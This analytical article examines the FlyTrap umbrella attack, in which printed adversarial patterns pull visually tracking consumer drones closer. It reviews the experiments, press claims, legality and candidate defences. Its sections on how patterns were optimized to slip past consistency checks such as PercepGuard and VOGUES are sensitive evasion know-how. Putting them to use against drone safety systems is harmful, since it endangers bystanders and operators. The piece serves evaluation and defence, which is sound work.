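Together, these comparisons make it likely that the drones responded to the printed image. They can't show whether the computation behind the successful pattern mattered, because that pattern showed a human figure and neither the black umbrella nor the MobileNet pattern did. The drones may simply have tracked the printed figure as a smaller person.

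The obvious comparison is the target-photo baseline, but the researchers report no flight with it on any of the three drones.

Their digital results give good reason to try it. An attacker can use a photograph without knowing the tracker, so all its scores are in effect black-box scores. On the three SiamRPN trackers, the photograph averaged 32.5 per cent in familiar scenes, while the human-shaped MixFormer pattern averaged 18.2 per cent on the same trackers and videos. Even in a new place, the photograph of a familiar person averaged 27.9 per cent. By the researchers' own measure, the photograph was the stronger attack on a tracker the attacker doesn't know.

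The photograph wouldn't necessarily beat the computed figure in flight, because mASR is a poor predictor of how far a drone will travel. It also did badly when it showed someone other than the person being tracked, whereas the computed figure resembles nobody in particular. The figure may also contain finer structure that strengthens the tracker's response in a way no photograph would.

If a photograph pulled in the Mini 4 Pro about as often as the computed pattern, the commercial results would not depend on adversarial machine learning. If the photograph failed where the pattern worked, the computation would have added an effect that persists after printing, at a distance and against an unknown tracker. A third umbrella with a plain human silhouette could then show whether a person-like outline is enough. The only umbrella that worked had a human figure on it, so present evidence suggests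 that likeness to a person is at least part of the explanation.

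## What can such an attack achieve outside the experiments, and what can it not?

A printed umbrella can pull in a drone only if the drone is following the person holding the umbrella and using its camera picture to keep its distance. The drone has to be near enough for the pattern to appear large and clear, the holder has to point the umbrella almost straight at the camera, and the operator has to leave the drone to fly itself. All of these conditions held in the test flights, but elsewhere the umbrella would probably be useless if even one were missing.

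### Who could use the umbrella?

A thief could not easily use this attack to take a drone that is filming a cyclist, because he would first have to make the tracker's box move from the cyclist to the umbrella. A pattern computed to get a high confidence score might do this if he stood close enough, but Xie and colleagues tested only the opposite case, in which a passer-by walked near a tracked person who was already holding the umbrella.

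The umbrella holder also has to notice the drone. Xie and colleagues concentrate on drones within 20 m partly because people are more likely to notice a drone following them at that range. But someone who hears a drone overhead may not know whether it is tracking them, tracking somebody else or being flown manually, and the umbrella helps only if the drone is tracking them.

They must also carry an umbrella with the right pattern. None of the three commercial drones reacted to a plain black one, although the title of Magill's (2026) report on the experiments for the trade site DroneLife, *The $20 Counter-Drone Tool You Probably Already Own*, suggests that any umbrella will do. DroneXL (2026) writes that the attack requires no technical expertise to deploy. That is true of opening the umbrella, but computing the pattern requires expertise.

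In the commercial flights, the drone locked on to the person before the umbrella opened. If the operator selects the target when the umbrella is already open, the template contains the pattern, and the drone may use the umbrella's size as the one to maintain. Nobody has tested this, but it matters because an operator who sees the drone lurch forward can stop it and select the person again. Xie and colleagues treat reselection as a weakness of attacks that make a tracker lose its target, but it might also interrupt a distance-pulling attack.

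At 5.6 metres a second, the speed the DJI Mini 4 Pro reached in the recorded flight, a drone covers 12 m in little more than two seconds, so the operator would have to react quickly. An operator watching the screen might still see the box jump to the umbrella and stop the drone in time, but one who has put the controller down while the drone films would probably be too late.

### How well does the holder have to aim?

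The only measurements of aim come from the digital test, in which the pattern still worked when aimed about 10 degrees off but not 30. Xie and colleagues simulated the angles because they could not control them precisely in the open air.

At a distance of 12 m, the drone can move about 2.1 m sideways before the umbrella is 10 degrees off, but at 2 m it can move only 35 cm. The holder therefore has to aim more carefully as the drone comes closer, which is also when it crosses their field of view fastest.

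A drone that approaches from above also changes its angle as it comes in. If the Mini 4 Pro in the recorded flight started 12 m away and the holder kept the umbrella 1.5 m above the ground, the drone was about 31 degrees above the horizontal at first and about 47 degrees at the last reading, even though it was losing height. An umbrella that stayed at the first angle would have ended up 16 degrees off, so the holder has to keep tilting it to follow the drone. An umbrella held upright against the rain would point far away from a drone at either angle.

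The result was probably weaker at 30 degrees because the simulated views used to make the patterns varied by only 5 degrees in each direction, so the patterns weren't designed for that much distortion. The smaller apparent size isn't the main cause, since a flat surface turned by 30 degrees looks only 13 per cent narrower. The 10-degree margin therefore applies to these patterns, and others might tolerate more or less.

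Xie and colleagues say they never had to aim more than once to get the results they report, but they knew where the drone was and what it was about to do. A frightened person who has just noticed a drone may not do as well, especially if she crouches behind the umbrella and can no longer see the drone.

### Does it work in any weather?

The claim that FlyTrap works in varied weather and lighting grew stronger in the press. Bell writes that it "can work" in such conditions, DroneXL writes that it does, and according to heise online's *FlyTrap disables autonomous targeting drones with an umbrella*, the scientists demonstrated it. No published result supports the two stronger versions. The researchers told a military news site, in *What is the 'FlyTrap' Method*, that they tested for about a year in various outdoor environments, but they give no success rate for rain, wind, low sun or dusk.

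Wind may be the most difficult of these, because an umbrella pointed sideways catches it. A gust that turns the umbrella by 30 degrees would spoil the aim, and one that bends the fabric would distort the pattern. In rain, the holder can't aim the umbrella at the drone and stay dry under it at the same time.

Tom's Hardware's *California scientists 'FlyTrap attack' on DJI drones demonstrated* adds that the pattern works at multiple angles and "even in motion". The drones did move, and the simulation supports a limited range of angles. But Xie and colleagues write that the holder can simply stand still, and they report no separate results for someone who walks or runs with the umbrella, as a fugitive would. Running would shake the umbrella and change the person's real distance from the drone, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

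The same article wrongly presents PDP and TGT as rival attacks, describing FlyTrap as more effective than "older PDP tech" and "Targeted Gradient Transfer (TGT)". In the paper, PDP stands for FlyTrap's own progressive distance-pulling, and TGT is the target-photo baseline.

### Drones that nobody tested

The umbrella does not work on a drone that a pilot flies by hand, because the pilot decides how close to come. It also does not work on a drone that follows the position signal of a phone or beacon. Manual flight matters more to a victim of surveillance, because a stalker can follow someone that way. The umbrella therefore protects against only some of the drones that a victim might face.

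The researchers worry most about police drones, but they tested none. One Skydio police drone has a 65-fold zoom that makes a number plate legible from about 250 m. At that distance, a strong zoom could make the pattern look as large as it does to a nearby consumer drone, so the tracker might still draw a small box. The drone's response is harder to predict, because its software might zoom in when the box shrinks instead of moving the aircraft.

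If the drone does fly closer, a pattern that cut the length of the box to a tenth would bring it from 250 m to 25 m, still well outside the range of a net gun. Aiming the pattern would be easy at 250 m, since the drone would have to move 44 m sideways to change the angle by 10 degrees, but the person on the ground would probably not know the drone was there.

Xie and colleagues designed and tested their umbrella patterns for ordinary colour cameras in daylight. Some police drones also track people in the dark, which requires a thermal camera or artificial light. A thermal camera records heat, and inks of different colours on the same cloth usually have much the same temperature, so most of the pattern should disappear from the picture.

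The evidence applies even less to military systems. NextGen Defense presents the umbrella as a way to defend against "strike drones", and Xie and colleagues list lethal drones among the threats people might use the method against. Taking this advice literally would be dangerous, because a drone that carries explosives tries to reach its target rather than keep its distance. A pattern that makes it fly closer would therefore help the attack. The method could make sense only against an armed drone that first watches from a fixed distance, and only if the user could disable it before it came close enough to kill.

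DroneXL speculated in February 2026 that researchers would demonstrate a similar technique against a police or military drone within six months.

### Would anyone notice the umbrella?

Xie and colleagues argue that the attack is stealthy, partly because the umbrella stays folded until the person needs it. To test whether it stands out when open, they surveyed 200 people in the United States through Prolific, a research recruitment website. The participants watched a video of a crowd, filmed on a day without sunshine, in which one person held an umbrella. Of the 200, 116 did not notice the umbrella, 65 noticed it but gave it little attention, and 19 gave it special attention. When asked, 158 said it was not abnormal to use an umbrella when it isn't raining.

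The participants then compared the FlyTrap umbrella with eight that anyone can buy. About 13 per cent picked it as the most eye-catching, which put it joint third of the nine. Only ten people picked it as the most suspicious, and three thought someone could use it for something illegal. Most of those who found it suspicious thought the pattern was unusual.

The figures in the paper's main text differ slightly from those in its appendix. For example, the share of people who found the umbrella most suspicious is 5.9 per cent in the main text and 5 per cent in the appendix. No whole number of people out of 200 gives 5.9 per cent, so the two sets of figures must come from different counts. The differences are too small to affect the conclusion.

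The wording of the questions matters more. Participants chose the *most* suspicious umbrella, so the answers rank the nine designs but do not measure how suspicious each one looks. If everybody had found the FlyTrap umbrella the second most suspicious, it would have scored zero. The questions were also about a person holding an umbrella on a dry day, not one crouching behind it and pointing it at a drone. That posture worked best in the flights and would look odd with any umbrella.

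A fugitive has to deceive the drone's operator, not passers-by. The operator sees the umbrella from above, knows that the person under it is a suspect, and may have read about FlyTrap. A police force could tell its pilots to take manual control whenever a tracked person opens an umbrella. The survey supports only the claim that the print doesn't alarm people who have no reason to think about drones. Centrum.cz's *Dron sám vletí do člověka, stačí mu ukázat potištěný deštník* goes much further and calls inconspicuousness as serious a part of the threat as the success rate.

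### Interference and self-protection

Alfred Chen, who leads the Irvine group with Xie, told Magill that the discovery is "a double-edged sword" because it could help suspects and smugglers as well as stalking victims. Chen said he had recently become the father of a girl and that protection against stalking mattered to him personally.

The tests apply more to the stalking case than to the police case. A stalker may well use a cheap consumer drone in follow mode, at short range and without a trained crew, and the researchers attacked drones of this kind. A police force can fly higher, use a longer lens, keep a pilot at the controls or send a second drone. Even against a stalker's drone, the umbrella is not a good form of self-protection, because most flights with the Mini 4 Pro ended at distances where the victim would still need a net gun. She would have to fire it while keeping the umbrella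 pointed at the drone, or have someone help her.

Another reason Xie and colleagues give for capturing a stalker's drone is that its flight logs may identify the pilot. According to DroneXL, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum in 2023 decoded the unencrypted radio signals that DJI drones broadcast and read the pilot's location from them in real time. A victim is unlikely to have the equipment, but the police could identify a pilot this way, which may be safer than bringing the drone down.

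Bringing the drone down is risky for the attacker. A drone flying at 5.6 metres a second hits as fast as an object dropped from 1.6 m, and its propellers are still turning. Someone hiding completely behind the umbrella, which the researchers found most effective, can't see it coming. The two models that crashed in the tests are ultralight, and a police drone would do more harm at the same speed. According to DroneXL, the original HoverAir X1 has no obstacle-avoidance sensors that might prevent a collision. In a crowd, the drone could hit a bystander.

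In the United States, such an attack may also be illegal. A drone is legally an aircraft, and Section 32 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a federal crime to wilfully damage, destroy or disable certain aircraft, including civil aircraft used in interstate commerce. The maximum sentence is twenty years. In an August 2020 advisory, the Federal Aviation Administration and three other federal bodies warned organisations that want to stop drones that physical methods, including nets, may break federal criminal law.

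The advisory does not discuss printed patterns. Opening an umbrella damages nothing, so the legal risk probably rises sharply when the holder fires a net or strikes the drone. Deliberately luring it into a collision might also count as damage. A stalking victim could plead self-defence, but a court would ask whether the drone threatened her and whether she had a less drastic way to protect herself.

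In England and Wales, the Criminal Damage Act 1971 makes it an offence to damage someone else's property intentionally or recklessly without lawful excuse. The United Kingdom's Air Navigation Order 2016 also forbids recklessly or negligently causing an aircraft to endanger a person or property. This could apply to someone who pulls a drone towards bystanders, even if nobody is hurt and the drone survives. If the drone's operator was using it to stalk someone, that offence wouldn't automatically excuse the person who brought the drone down.

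### What have the manufacturers done?

Xie and colleagues don't say when they warned DJI and HoverAir, or how the companies responded. The warning came before any public release, and according to DroneXL the preprint dates from September 2025, so the companies had at least five months' notice before the symposium.

DJI has commented once, to the military news site. A spokesperson confirmed that the researchers had shared their findings but declined to discuss the uses they described, saying that DJI's products "are not intended for military purposes". This does not address the study, in which the researchers attacked two DJI consumer drones on a sports field and considered stalking, policing and border control. In the same statement, DJI listed public safety among the purposes of its drones. It did not say whether it has reproduced the problem, which other models have it or whether a fix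 is coming.

DroneXL also asked DJI for comment, but its article contains no reply. HoverAir does not appear to have responded publicly. Neither company is known to have announced a firmware change that addresses the attack, and no other group appears to have published a replication of the flights by early October 2026. Either company could have changed its tracking software without announcing it, which only new flights would reveal.

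On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made drones to its list of equipment it considers a security risk. DroneXL reports that a waiver for firmware updates runs until January 2027. If the waiver lapses without a replacement, a later fix for such attacks might not reach these drones in the United States.

Xie and colleagues did not compare software versions, so their experiments can't support the claim by Centrum.cz, a Czech news site, that the tracking fails whatever version the drone has. DroneXL also suggests that no update could help, because the weakness is an assumption built into visual tracking rather than a bug with a patch. An earlier Centrum.cz article likewise describes a flaw in the architecture, but explains that "cannot be fixed in software" means only that an ordinary update to one model would not be enough.

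Their own position is more cautious. Their conference slides list two software changes as future work: better training of the tracker and mathematical guarantees of its reliability. They also suspect that the Mini 4 Pro resisted better than the smaller drones because its software checks the state of its tracking. A software update can't add the missing scale to a single picture, but it can change how a drone reacts when the box around a person suddenly shrinks.

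## Can software detect that the tracker is being misled?

A drone could stop approaching if its software detected that the bounding box no longer surrounded the whole person. The tracker's confidence score doesn't reveal this error, because an adversarial pattern keeps the score high. A consistency check compares the tracker's output with other evidence and raises an alarm when the two don't match. Xie and colleagues tested three such checks, all developed mainly for self-driving cars, and report that FlyTrap can bypass each one. Their evidence is convincing for one check but much weaker for the other two.

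### The shape and movement of the box

The box around a walking person is usally tall and narrow, and it moves across the picture differently from the box around a car. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023) used these differences to build PercepGuard, described in *That Person Moves Like A Car*. It is meant to catch attacks that make a car's software misclassify an object, such as a screen on the back of a car that makes the vehicle behind recognise a person. A small neural network classifies the object from its recent boxes alone. If the detector labels the object a person but the boxes resemble a car's, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

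In tests on driving videos, the check caught up to 99 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms in at most 5 per cent of normal cases. Detection fell to 85.6 per cent against adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the check and designs the pattern to pass it too. Man and colleagues raised detection back to 99 per cent in simulation by also giving the network the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. With this information, an object classified as a person is suspicious if it keeps pace with a fast car, whatever the shape of its bounding box.

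PercepGuard did less well in an outside test. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, ran it on 147 attack sequences and reports an F1 score of 0.781. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. With equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences, the original rates of 99 per cent detection and 5 per cent false alarms would give about 0.97.

PercepGuard also has less information to use on a drone. It assumes a camera fixed to a car, while a drone turns and moves to keep the box central and at a constant size. During a distance-pulling attack, the software also still correctly classifies the target as a person. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) tested PercepGuard on attacks that moved a tracker's box sideways or made it disappear, and it detected none of them. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced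 Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard detected an attack on a car's laser sensor in only 4 of 400 scenes. That attack shifted the boxes only slightly.

PercepGuard did better against FlyTrap patterns that were not designed to evade it. Xie and colleagues gave its published network the tracker's last ten boxes and counted an alarm whenever the network classified them as anything other than a pedestrian. The alarm rate averaged 0.7 per cent in normal tracking and 60.7 per cent under attack. When they computed patterns that also gave the tracker's box a person's proportions, the rate fell to 2.8 per cent.

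The comparison may not isolate that change, because the paper calls the earlier patterns "vanilla", a word it uses elsewhere for patterns without the progressive design. Even so, 2.8 per cent is low, and the evasive patterns were no weaker as attacks. Their average mASR, the score for shrinking the box on recorded video, was about 57 per cent, compared with 53.6 per cent for progressive patterns not designed to evade the check. PercepGuard therefore offers a drone little protection against an attacker who knows about it.

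PhyScout, from 2024, also examines the contents of the box. According to Xie and colleagues, it follows distinctive points inside the box and uses the vehicle's own movement to reconstruct their 3D positions. They argue that a printed pattern could supply suitable points, but they did not test this. Such a pattern might not work, because points printed on an umbrella stay at the umbrella's real distance whatever the design.

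### A body inside the box

Muller and colleagues, who had earlier built the projector attack AttrackZone, designed VOGUES specifically to detect attacks on trackers. It uses a pose estimator, a network that locates the head, limbs and torso, to find each body in the picture and draws a rectangle around it. It then divides the area that this rectangle shares with the tracker's box by the total area the two cover together. If the result is below 0.5, VOGUES raises an alarm. Another network examines how the pose changes over time and raises an alarm if the movement looks unnatural.

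The 0.5 limit allows for error in both networks, but an attack can also stay within it. If the tracker's box lies inside the body's rectangle and has the same proportions but half the area, the overlap score is exactly 0.5 and VOGUES raises no alarm. The box is then about 71 per cent as tall as the body, which would bring a drone from 12 m to 8.5 m, just within range of a net gun. A stricter limit would prevent this but cause more false alarms.

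In the original tests, VOGUES caught 99.49 per cent of digital attacks on pedestrians and all 32 of the physical ones. The false-alarm rate was 2.98 per cent for surveillance images and 1.78 per cent for driving videos. The paper also gives an overall rate of 3.29 per cent, which can't be an average of the two because it is higher than both. Weighted by the published sample sizes, the average should be about 2.4 per cent.

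Muller and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks and concluded they were impractical. To deceive the tracker and the pose estimator together, an attacker had to alter the picture about 50 per cent more strongly, which requires more light from a projector. They estimate that an attack in daylight would need a projector costing around $375,000. All the adaptive attacks they carried out with a real projector set off the alarm.

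An umbrella removes most of that difficulty because sunlight illuminates the print. This is consistent with one of the group's earlier simulations, which restricted the adaptive attack to surfaces a projector could reach but allowed unlimited brightness. In that simulation, 85 per cent of the attacks still succeeded without an alarm.

Xie and colleagues had to adapt VOGUES to a tracker that follows only one person. The original also raises an alarm when it finds a body that has no box, so it might detect an attacker whose legs remained visible beside a printed figure. A single-object tracker draws no box around passers-by, so the adapted version used only the detected person who best matched the tracker's box. They also had to retrain the network that evaluates movement, because the original network was not public. The table shows the share of frames that set off an alarm.

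| Tracker | Normal tracking | FlyTrap | FlyTrap designed to evade VOGUES | Ordinary umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 3.1% | 93.7% | 32.4% | 51.6% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet | 4.2% | 89.3% | 77.9% | 75.6% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet | 3.4% | 91.4% | 54.4% | 73.0% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet | 3.9% | 80.8% | 44.8% | 65.1% |
| Average | 3.7% | 88.8% | 52.4% | 66.3% |

The evasive patterns still set off the alarm in about half of all frames. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of deceiving the object detector consistently in every frame and video. But they count the result as a success for FlyTrap because an ordinary umbrella causes even more alarms on three of the four trackers. They argue that a usable check must tolerate ordinary umbrellas, since trackers mostly keep working when someone opens one.

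That argument shows only that VOGUES can't tell a hostile umbrella from a harmless one, not that the attack goes unnoticed. A drone that became cautious whenever any umbrella hid its target would be annoying to use in the rain, but it would resist much of the attack.

PhySense uses a wider range of visual evidence. It places every object in a three-dimensional model of the scene and checks whether the object's size, texture, behaviour and relation to other objects fit its supposed class. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report over 99 per cent detection accuracy on driving datasets and slightly weaker results in 8.6 hours of road tests. Xie and colleagues did not test FlyTrap against it. A single camera can't distinguish a small printed figure from a person farther away, so the size check works only if the software gets the distance from another source.

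### The smoothness of the flight

*VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to detect real-world attacks on the cameras of self-driving cars by monitoring the car's own movement. A statistical model predicts the car's next speed from its recent speeds, and a large error sets off an alarm. This can work because attacks on object detectors often succeed in some frames and fail in others, so a car under attack may repeatedly brake and speed up.

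A tracker is steadier because it searches near the last box and may penalise sudden changes in size. The resulting flight can look as if the drone is following someone who is walking away. FlyTrap can make the movement even smoother by shrinking the box in stages.

Xie and colleagues tested VisionGuard in a drone simulator, with the person and the drone moving along a single line. They sent the simulated drone a series of target positions in place of a tracker's output. They trained the statistical model on one normal sequence and tested it on two others, one normal and one attack, each about 13 seconds long. They tried many alarm thresholds, and the attack never set off the alarm, even at thresholds where normal tracking did.

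Two short sequences are too few to establish a detection rate. The simulated attack may also have been gentler than a real one. In the recorded flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro sped forwards while descending rapidly. A person breaking into a run might cause the forward acceleration, but a rapid descent at the same time would be unusual on level ground. Running VisionGuard on the logs of the commercial flights would be a better test.

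### Why can one pattern satisfy several checks?

PercepGuard and VOGUES depend on the same picture as the tracker, and VisionGuard monitors movement that results from the tracker's output. Someone who controls a large part of that picture can influence both sides of each comparison. When computing the pattern, the attacker only needs to add a penalty for whatever would set off the alarm. For VOGUES, Xie and colleagues optimized the pattern so that the object detector would find a person in the same small box and the pose estimator would report the pose the person had before opening the umbrella.

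These requirements restrict the attacker, because a printed pose can't change and the person has to adopt a matching one just before the umbrella opens. Xie and colleagues assume that the person can do this. The patterns also became somewhat weaker. Average mASR fell from 53.6 to 48.0 per cent, although it rose against the AlexNet tracker. Xie and colleagues describe the effect on each tracker as within 10 per cent, but mASR against the ResNet tracker fell by 10.2 points, a fifth of its earlier value.

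The attacker also needs to know which checks the drone uses. Xie and colleagues had copies of the detector and the pose estimator when they computed the evasive patterns. They tested these patterns only on recorded video and reported no pattern designed to pass two checks at once. A drone maker could make evasion harder by keeping its checks secret, unless attackers bought the drone and extracted its software.

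Researchers are still developing checks that detect when a tracker is being misled. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to detect disagreements between a car's overlapping cameras and between successive images. An attack is harder to keep consistent across two cameras than across successive frames from one, but a drone can compare views only if at least two of its cameras face the person.

### How many alarms would a user accept?

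A false-alarm rate of 3.7 per cent can produce many false alarms because it applies to every frame. If the check runs 20 times a second, close to the 23 frames a second that VOGUES achieved on a laptop, it runs 1,200 times in a minute of flight.

| Check and situation | Alarms per minute | Seconds per minute in alarm |
|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard, normal tracking | 8 | 0.4 |
| PercepGuard, pattern designed to evade it | 34 | 1.7 |
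| VOGUES, normal tracking | 44 | 2.2 |
| VOGUES, ordinary umbrella | 796 | 40 |
| VOGUES, pattern designed to evade it | 629 | 31 |

Pilots would not accept 44 warnings a minute, so the software has to ignore isolated ones. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020), a study of attacks on car cameras, proposed counting an anomaly as an attack only if it lasts longer than the short gaps a tracking system normally tolerates.

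A drone could react only when at least 5 of the 20 checks in a second raise an alarm. If errors were independent between frames, this rule would cause one false reaction about every 25 minutes of normal tracking with VOGUES. Under the same assumption, the evasive patterns would trigger a reaction in nearly every second at the average alarm rate of 52.4 per cent, and in about 83 per cent of seconds at MixFormer's lower rate, so VOGUES would still detect the attack quickly. The rule would not help PercepGuard, because its alarm rate under an evasive attack is lower than VOGUES's rate in normal flight.

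But real errors are not independent. If the person walks behind a tree, the pose estimator may fail for two seconds straight. The 2.2 seconds of false alarms per minute could then be a single interruption every minute, and the drone would react to each one. The attack results have the same ambiguity. An alarm rate of 52.4 per cent could mean that every approach sets off many alarms, or that about half the approaches set off alarms throughout and the rest none at all. Xie and colleagues report only the share of frames, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

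Waiting a full second also lets a drone flying at the Mini 4 Pro's recorded speed cover almost half of a 12 m starting distance. A DJI Neo or HoverAir X1, which starts at 2 m, could hit the umbrella within that second. These small drones would have to react after fewer frames and accept more false alarms.

VOGUES only raises an alarm and leaves the response to the vehicle's other software. Muller and colleagues suggest that a car could drive more cautiously after one alarm and hand control to a human after several in a row. A drone could respond mildly by keeping the camera on the person but flying no closer until the alarm clears. A false alarm would then make a few seconds of a hobby pilot's film less well framed, so frequent false alarms might be tolerable.

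A police pilot might disagree, because a drone that stops approaching can lose a fleeing suspect. An ordinary umbrella, without a computed pattern, would then help a suspect escape. The attacker could no longer capture the drone but could still interrupt the pursuit.

### Hardening the tracker

A manufacturer could try to make the tracker itself harder to mislead instead of adding a check. In adversarial training, engineers add attacked images, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Xie and colleagues object that existing methods mainly protect networks that classify objects, while a tracker has to produce the right box around its target. They say they knew of no adversarial training or certified defence made specifically for single-object trackers.

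Retraining on attack data can be adapted to other tasks, but it doesn't always help much. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack*, the researchers used data from their own attack to retrain a network that predicts the paths of other road users. The collision rate under attack fell only from 40 to 35 per cent, and predictions in normal scenes became slightly less accurate. A tracker might respond better or worse to retraining, and the attacker could compute a new pattern against the retrained version.

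Input transformation blurs, compresses or otherwise changes each picture before the tracker receives it, to destroy the fine details on which an adversarial pattern depends. Xie and colleagues consider this ineffective against patterns that, like theirs, were computed over many simulated changes. This is plausible, since a pattern that survives printing and a distant camera should survive some blurring. However, they did not test any transformation against FlyTrap, and their simulated changes did not include every kind that a defender might use.

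Run-time purification means estimating the misleading part of each picture and trying to cancel it. Jia and colleagues proposed this defence for trackers in 2020. Xie and colleagues object that it is designed for faint changes to pixels rather than a bold printed surface, and that it is too slow for a drone. The defence refines its correction in steps, each requiring a run through the network and a backward calculation that takes about twice as long. Ten steps would therefore take as long as 30 ordinary runs. A tracker that normally processes 25 frames a second would process less than one, and a moving person could leave the search region between frames.

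Muller and colleagues also object that the method corrects for an attack even when there is none, which can push the tracker's box off the target. Faster chips would not solve this problem.

Certified defences guarantee mathematically that no pattern within stated limits can change the network's answer. A survey by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues describes such defences against printed patches for classifying images, detecting objects and dividing a picture into regions. One common technique covers different parts of the picture in turn and compares the network's answers. If the patch is small, at least one cover hides all of it and leaves enough of the object to recognise. An open umbrella hides most of the person holding it, so covering the umbrella could leave little more than the person's legs visible to the tracker.

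A guarantee for a tracking drone would also have to limit the error in the box's size. If the box could never be less than 80 per cent of the person's true height in the image, a drone that starts 12 m away and keeps the box's height constant would come no closer than 9.6 m. The guarantee would have to cover the whole flight, because an error in one frame affects the tracker's search in the next.

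## Would an independent distance measurement solve the problem?

A direct distance measurement would remove the weakness that the umbrella exploits, because shrinking the bounding box doesn't change how far away the umbrella is. Many consumer drones already carry suitable sensors for avoiding obstacles. But these sensors help only if the follow software uses their readings, and researchers have shown that patterns and lights can falsify some of those readings too.

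Nobody appears to have tested FlyTrap against a follow mode known to use measured distance. Of the three commercial drones that Xie and colleagues attacked, only the DJI Mini 4 Pro had obstacle sensors, and how those sensors affected its flights is unknown. The case for every other measure rests on geometry, manufacturers' specifications and attacks on other machines.

### Two cameras

A stereo camera uses the same geometry as the sideways slide described earlier, but it takes both pictures at the same moment through lenses a fixed distance apart, so a walking person doesn't spoil the result. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *DoubleStar*, give the formula as

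z = f b / (p_l − p_r),

where z is the distance, f is the focal length in pixels, b is the gap between the lenses, and p_l and p_r are the object's horizontal positions in the left and right pictures. The object's real size does not appear.

With lenses 10 cm apart and the earlier example's focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person at 12 m shifts by about 8 pixels between the two images, and a person at 3 m by 33. A one-pixel error would increase the estimate from 12 m to 13.6 m, but from 3 m to only 3.1 m. Stereo therefore becomes more accurate as the drone approaches. At 250 m, where a police drone with a zoom lens might operate, the shift would be less than half a pixel, too small for a useful check.

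The software also has to find the same point in both pictures, which is difficult on a blank wall or in the dark. According to the dealer DrDrone, the Mini 4 Pro's sensors need clear surface patterns and more than 15 lux, roughly the light on a well-lit street at night. A boldly printed umbrella in daylight meets both conditions.

A second camera also helps when the scene contains pictures of objects. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) tested scenes that included printed and replayed images, and found that single-camera networks made large errors even after their scale had been corrected using the true distances. Stereo methods, which match two images, were far more accurate, and did about as well as the paper's own method. A human figure on an umbrella is the same kind of illusion. A single-camera network may treat it as a distant person, but stereo matching should return the distance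 to the cloth.

### Timing light or radio

A time-of-flight sensor sends out light and measures how long the reflection takes to return. Lidar does this with a laser. The reflection from an umbrella 12 m away arrives after 80 billionths of a second. Different inks may reflect different amounts of light, but they don't change its travel time, so an ordinary printed pattern should not alter the measured distance.

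Lidar fails when too little of its light comes back. DJI specifies a range of 0.5 to 25 m for the forward lidar on its Mini 5 Pro at night, for surfaces that reflect more than 10 per cent of the light, but gives no daytime range. Infrared light from the sun can mask a weak reflection, so the range may be shorter in the conditions where the umbrella works. If there is no lidar reading, the safe response is for the drone to stop approaching instead of relying on the box alone.

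The lidar must also point at the umbrella. Its field of view covers 60 degrees vertically, so if it points straight ahead, it reaches only 30 degrees below the horizontal. In the recorded flight of the Mini 4 Pro, the umbrella was probably 31 to 47 degrees below the horizontal, so the lidar on a level Mini 5 Pro in the same position would miss it. Flying forward tilts the drone's nose down and might bring the umbrella into view, but braking tilts the nose up again.

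Lidar can also be attacked. The trajectory-prediction attack on self-driving cars shifted the positions that a car's lidar reported. But attacking the sensor itself, as that attack did, is much harder for someone on foot than opening an umbrella.

A drone that follows its own user can measure the distance to a device the user carries. A phone can transmit its satellite position at no extra cost, but the position is often wrong by several metres, which is too much for a drone that follows from 2 m. A radio beacon answers the drone's signal after a known delay, and the drone calculates the distance from the rest of the round-trip time. Some of these systems are accurate to tens of centimetres, although walls and bodies can block or delay the signal.

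A stranger under surveillance would not carry a beacon, so beacons would mainly protect drones that people have little reason to attack, such as one filming its own user on a bicycle.

### Which drones have these sensors?

In 2021, Zhou and colleagues wrote that lidar was too large and expensive to be popular on drones, so stereo cameras had become the standard way to measure depth. DC Rainmaker's *DJI Air 3S Lidar vs The Gauntlet* (2024) describes the Air 3S, released in October 2024, as DJI's first consumer drone with forward lidar. A year later, DJI launched the Neo 2, a 151 g drone with forward lidar that costs €239 (DJI, 2025). DJI doesn't publish the sensor's cost, but price and weight no longer rule out lidar, even on a drone this small.

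The table shows the forward sensors on the three drones that Xie and colleagues tested and on three newer ones. The ranges for the Mavic 4 Pro come from the dealer Infinit Drones, and the other ranges come from DJI's specifications. DC Rainmaker's *DJI Neo vs The Gauntlet* (2024) reports that neither the original Neo nor the Hover X1 has obstacle-avoidance sensors.

| Drone | Forward obstacle sensors | Stated measuring range |
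|---|---|---|
| HoverAir X1 | None | None |
| DJI Neo | None | None |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | Stereo cameras | 0.5–18 m |
| DJI Neo 2 | Single-camera vision and lidar | Camera 0.5–10 m, lidar 0.3–8 m |
| DJI Mini 5 Pro | Stereo cameras and lidar | Cameras 0.5–18 m, lidar 0.5–25 m at night |
| DJI Mavic 4 Pro | Stereo cameras and lidar | Cameras 0.5–24 m |

DJI also gives a "detection range" of 200 m for the cameras on the Mini 4 Pro and Mini 5 Pro. This presumably means that the drone can detect something ahead without measuring its distance accurately, so such detection would be of little use for following at a fixed distance.

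On the Neo 2, only the lidar can measure distance without inferring it from a single image. Its 8 m range easily covers a target 2 m away, but not one 12 m away.

### Having a sensor and using it

DJI's launch text says that the Neo 2's sensors detect obstacles in real time. *Compared with DJI Neo, what are the main improvements*, by the dealer heliguy, adds that the drone can avoid them while it tracks someone from the front or side. For the Mini 5 Pro, heliguy's *What are the benefits of the forward-facing LiDAR* lists stopping for obstacles at night and returning home safely in the dark. None of these pages describes the sensors as setting the distance to the person, but the software may still use their measurements for that.

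The Mini 4 Pro's flights give better evidence. DJI rates its forward stereo cameras for distances up to 18 m and flying speeds up to 12 m/s. The drone started 12 m from the umbrella and reached 5.6 m/s in the recorded flight, so the hardware should have been able to measure the approach. The drone still came within 9 m in six of ten flights. The follow software may have ignored the stereo distance, given more weight to the box, or lacked a good reading at the angle from which the drone approached.

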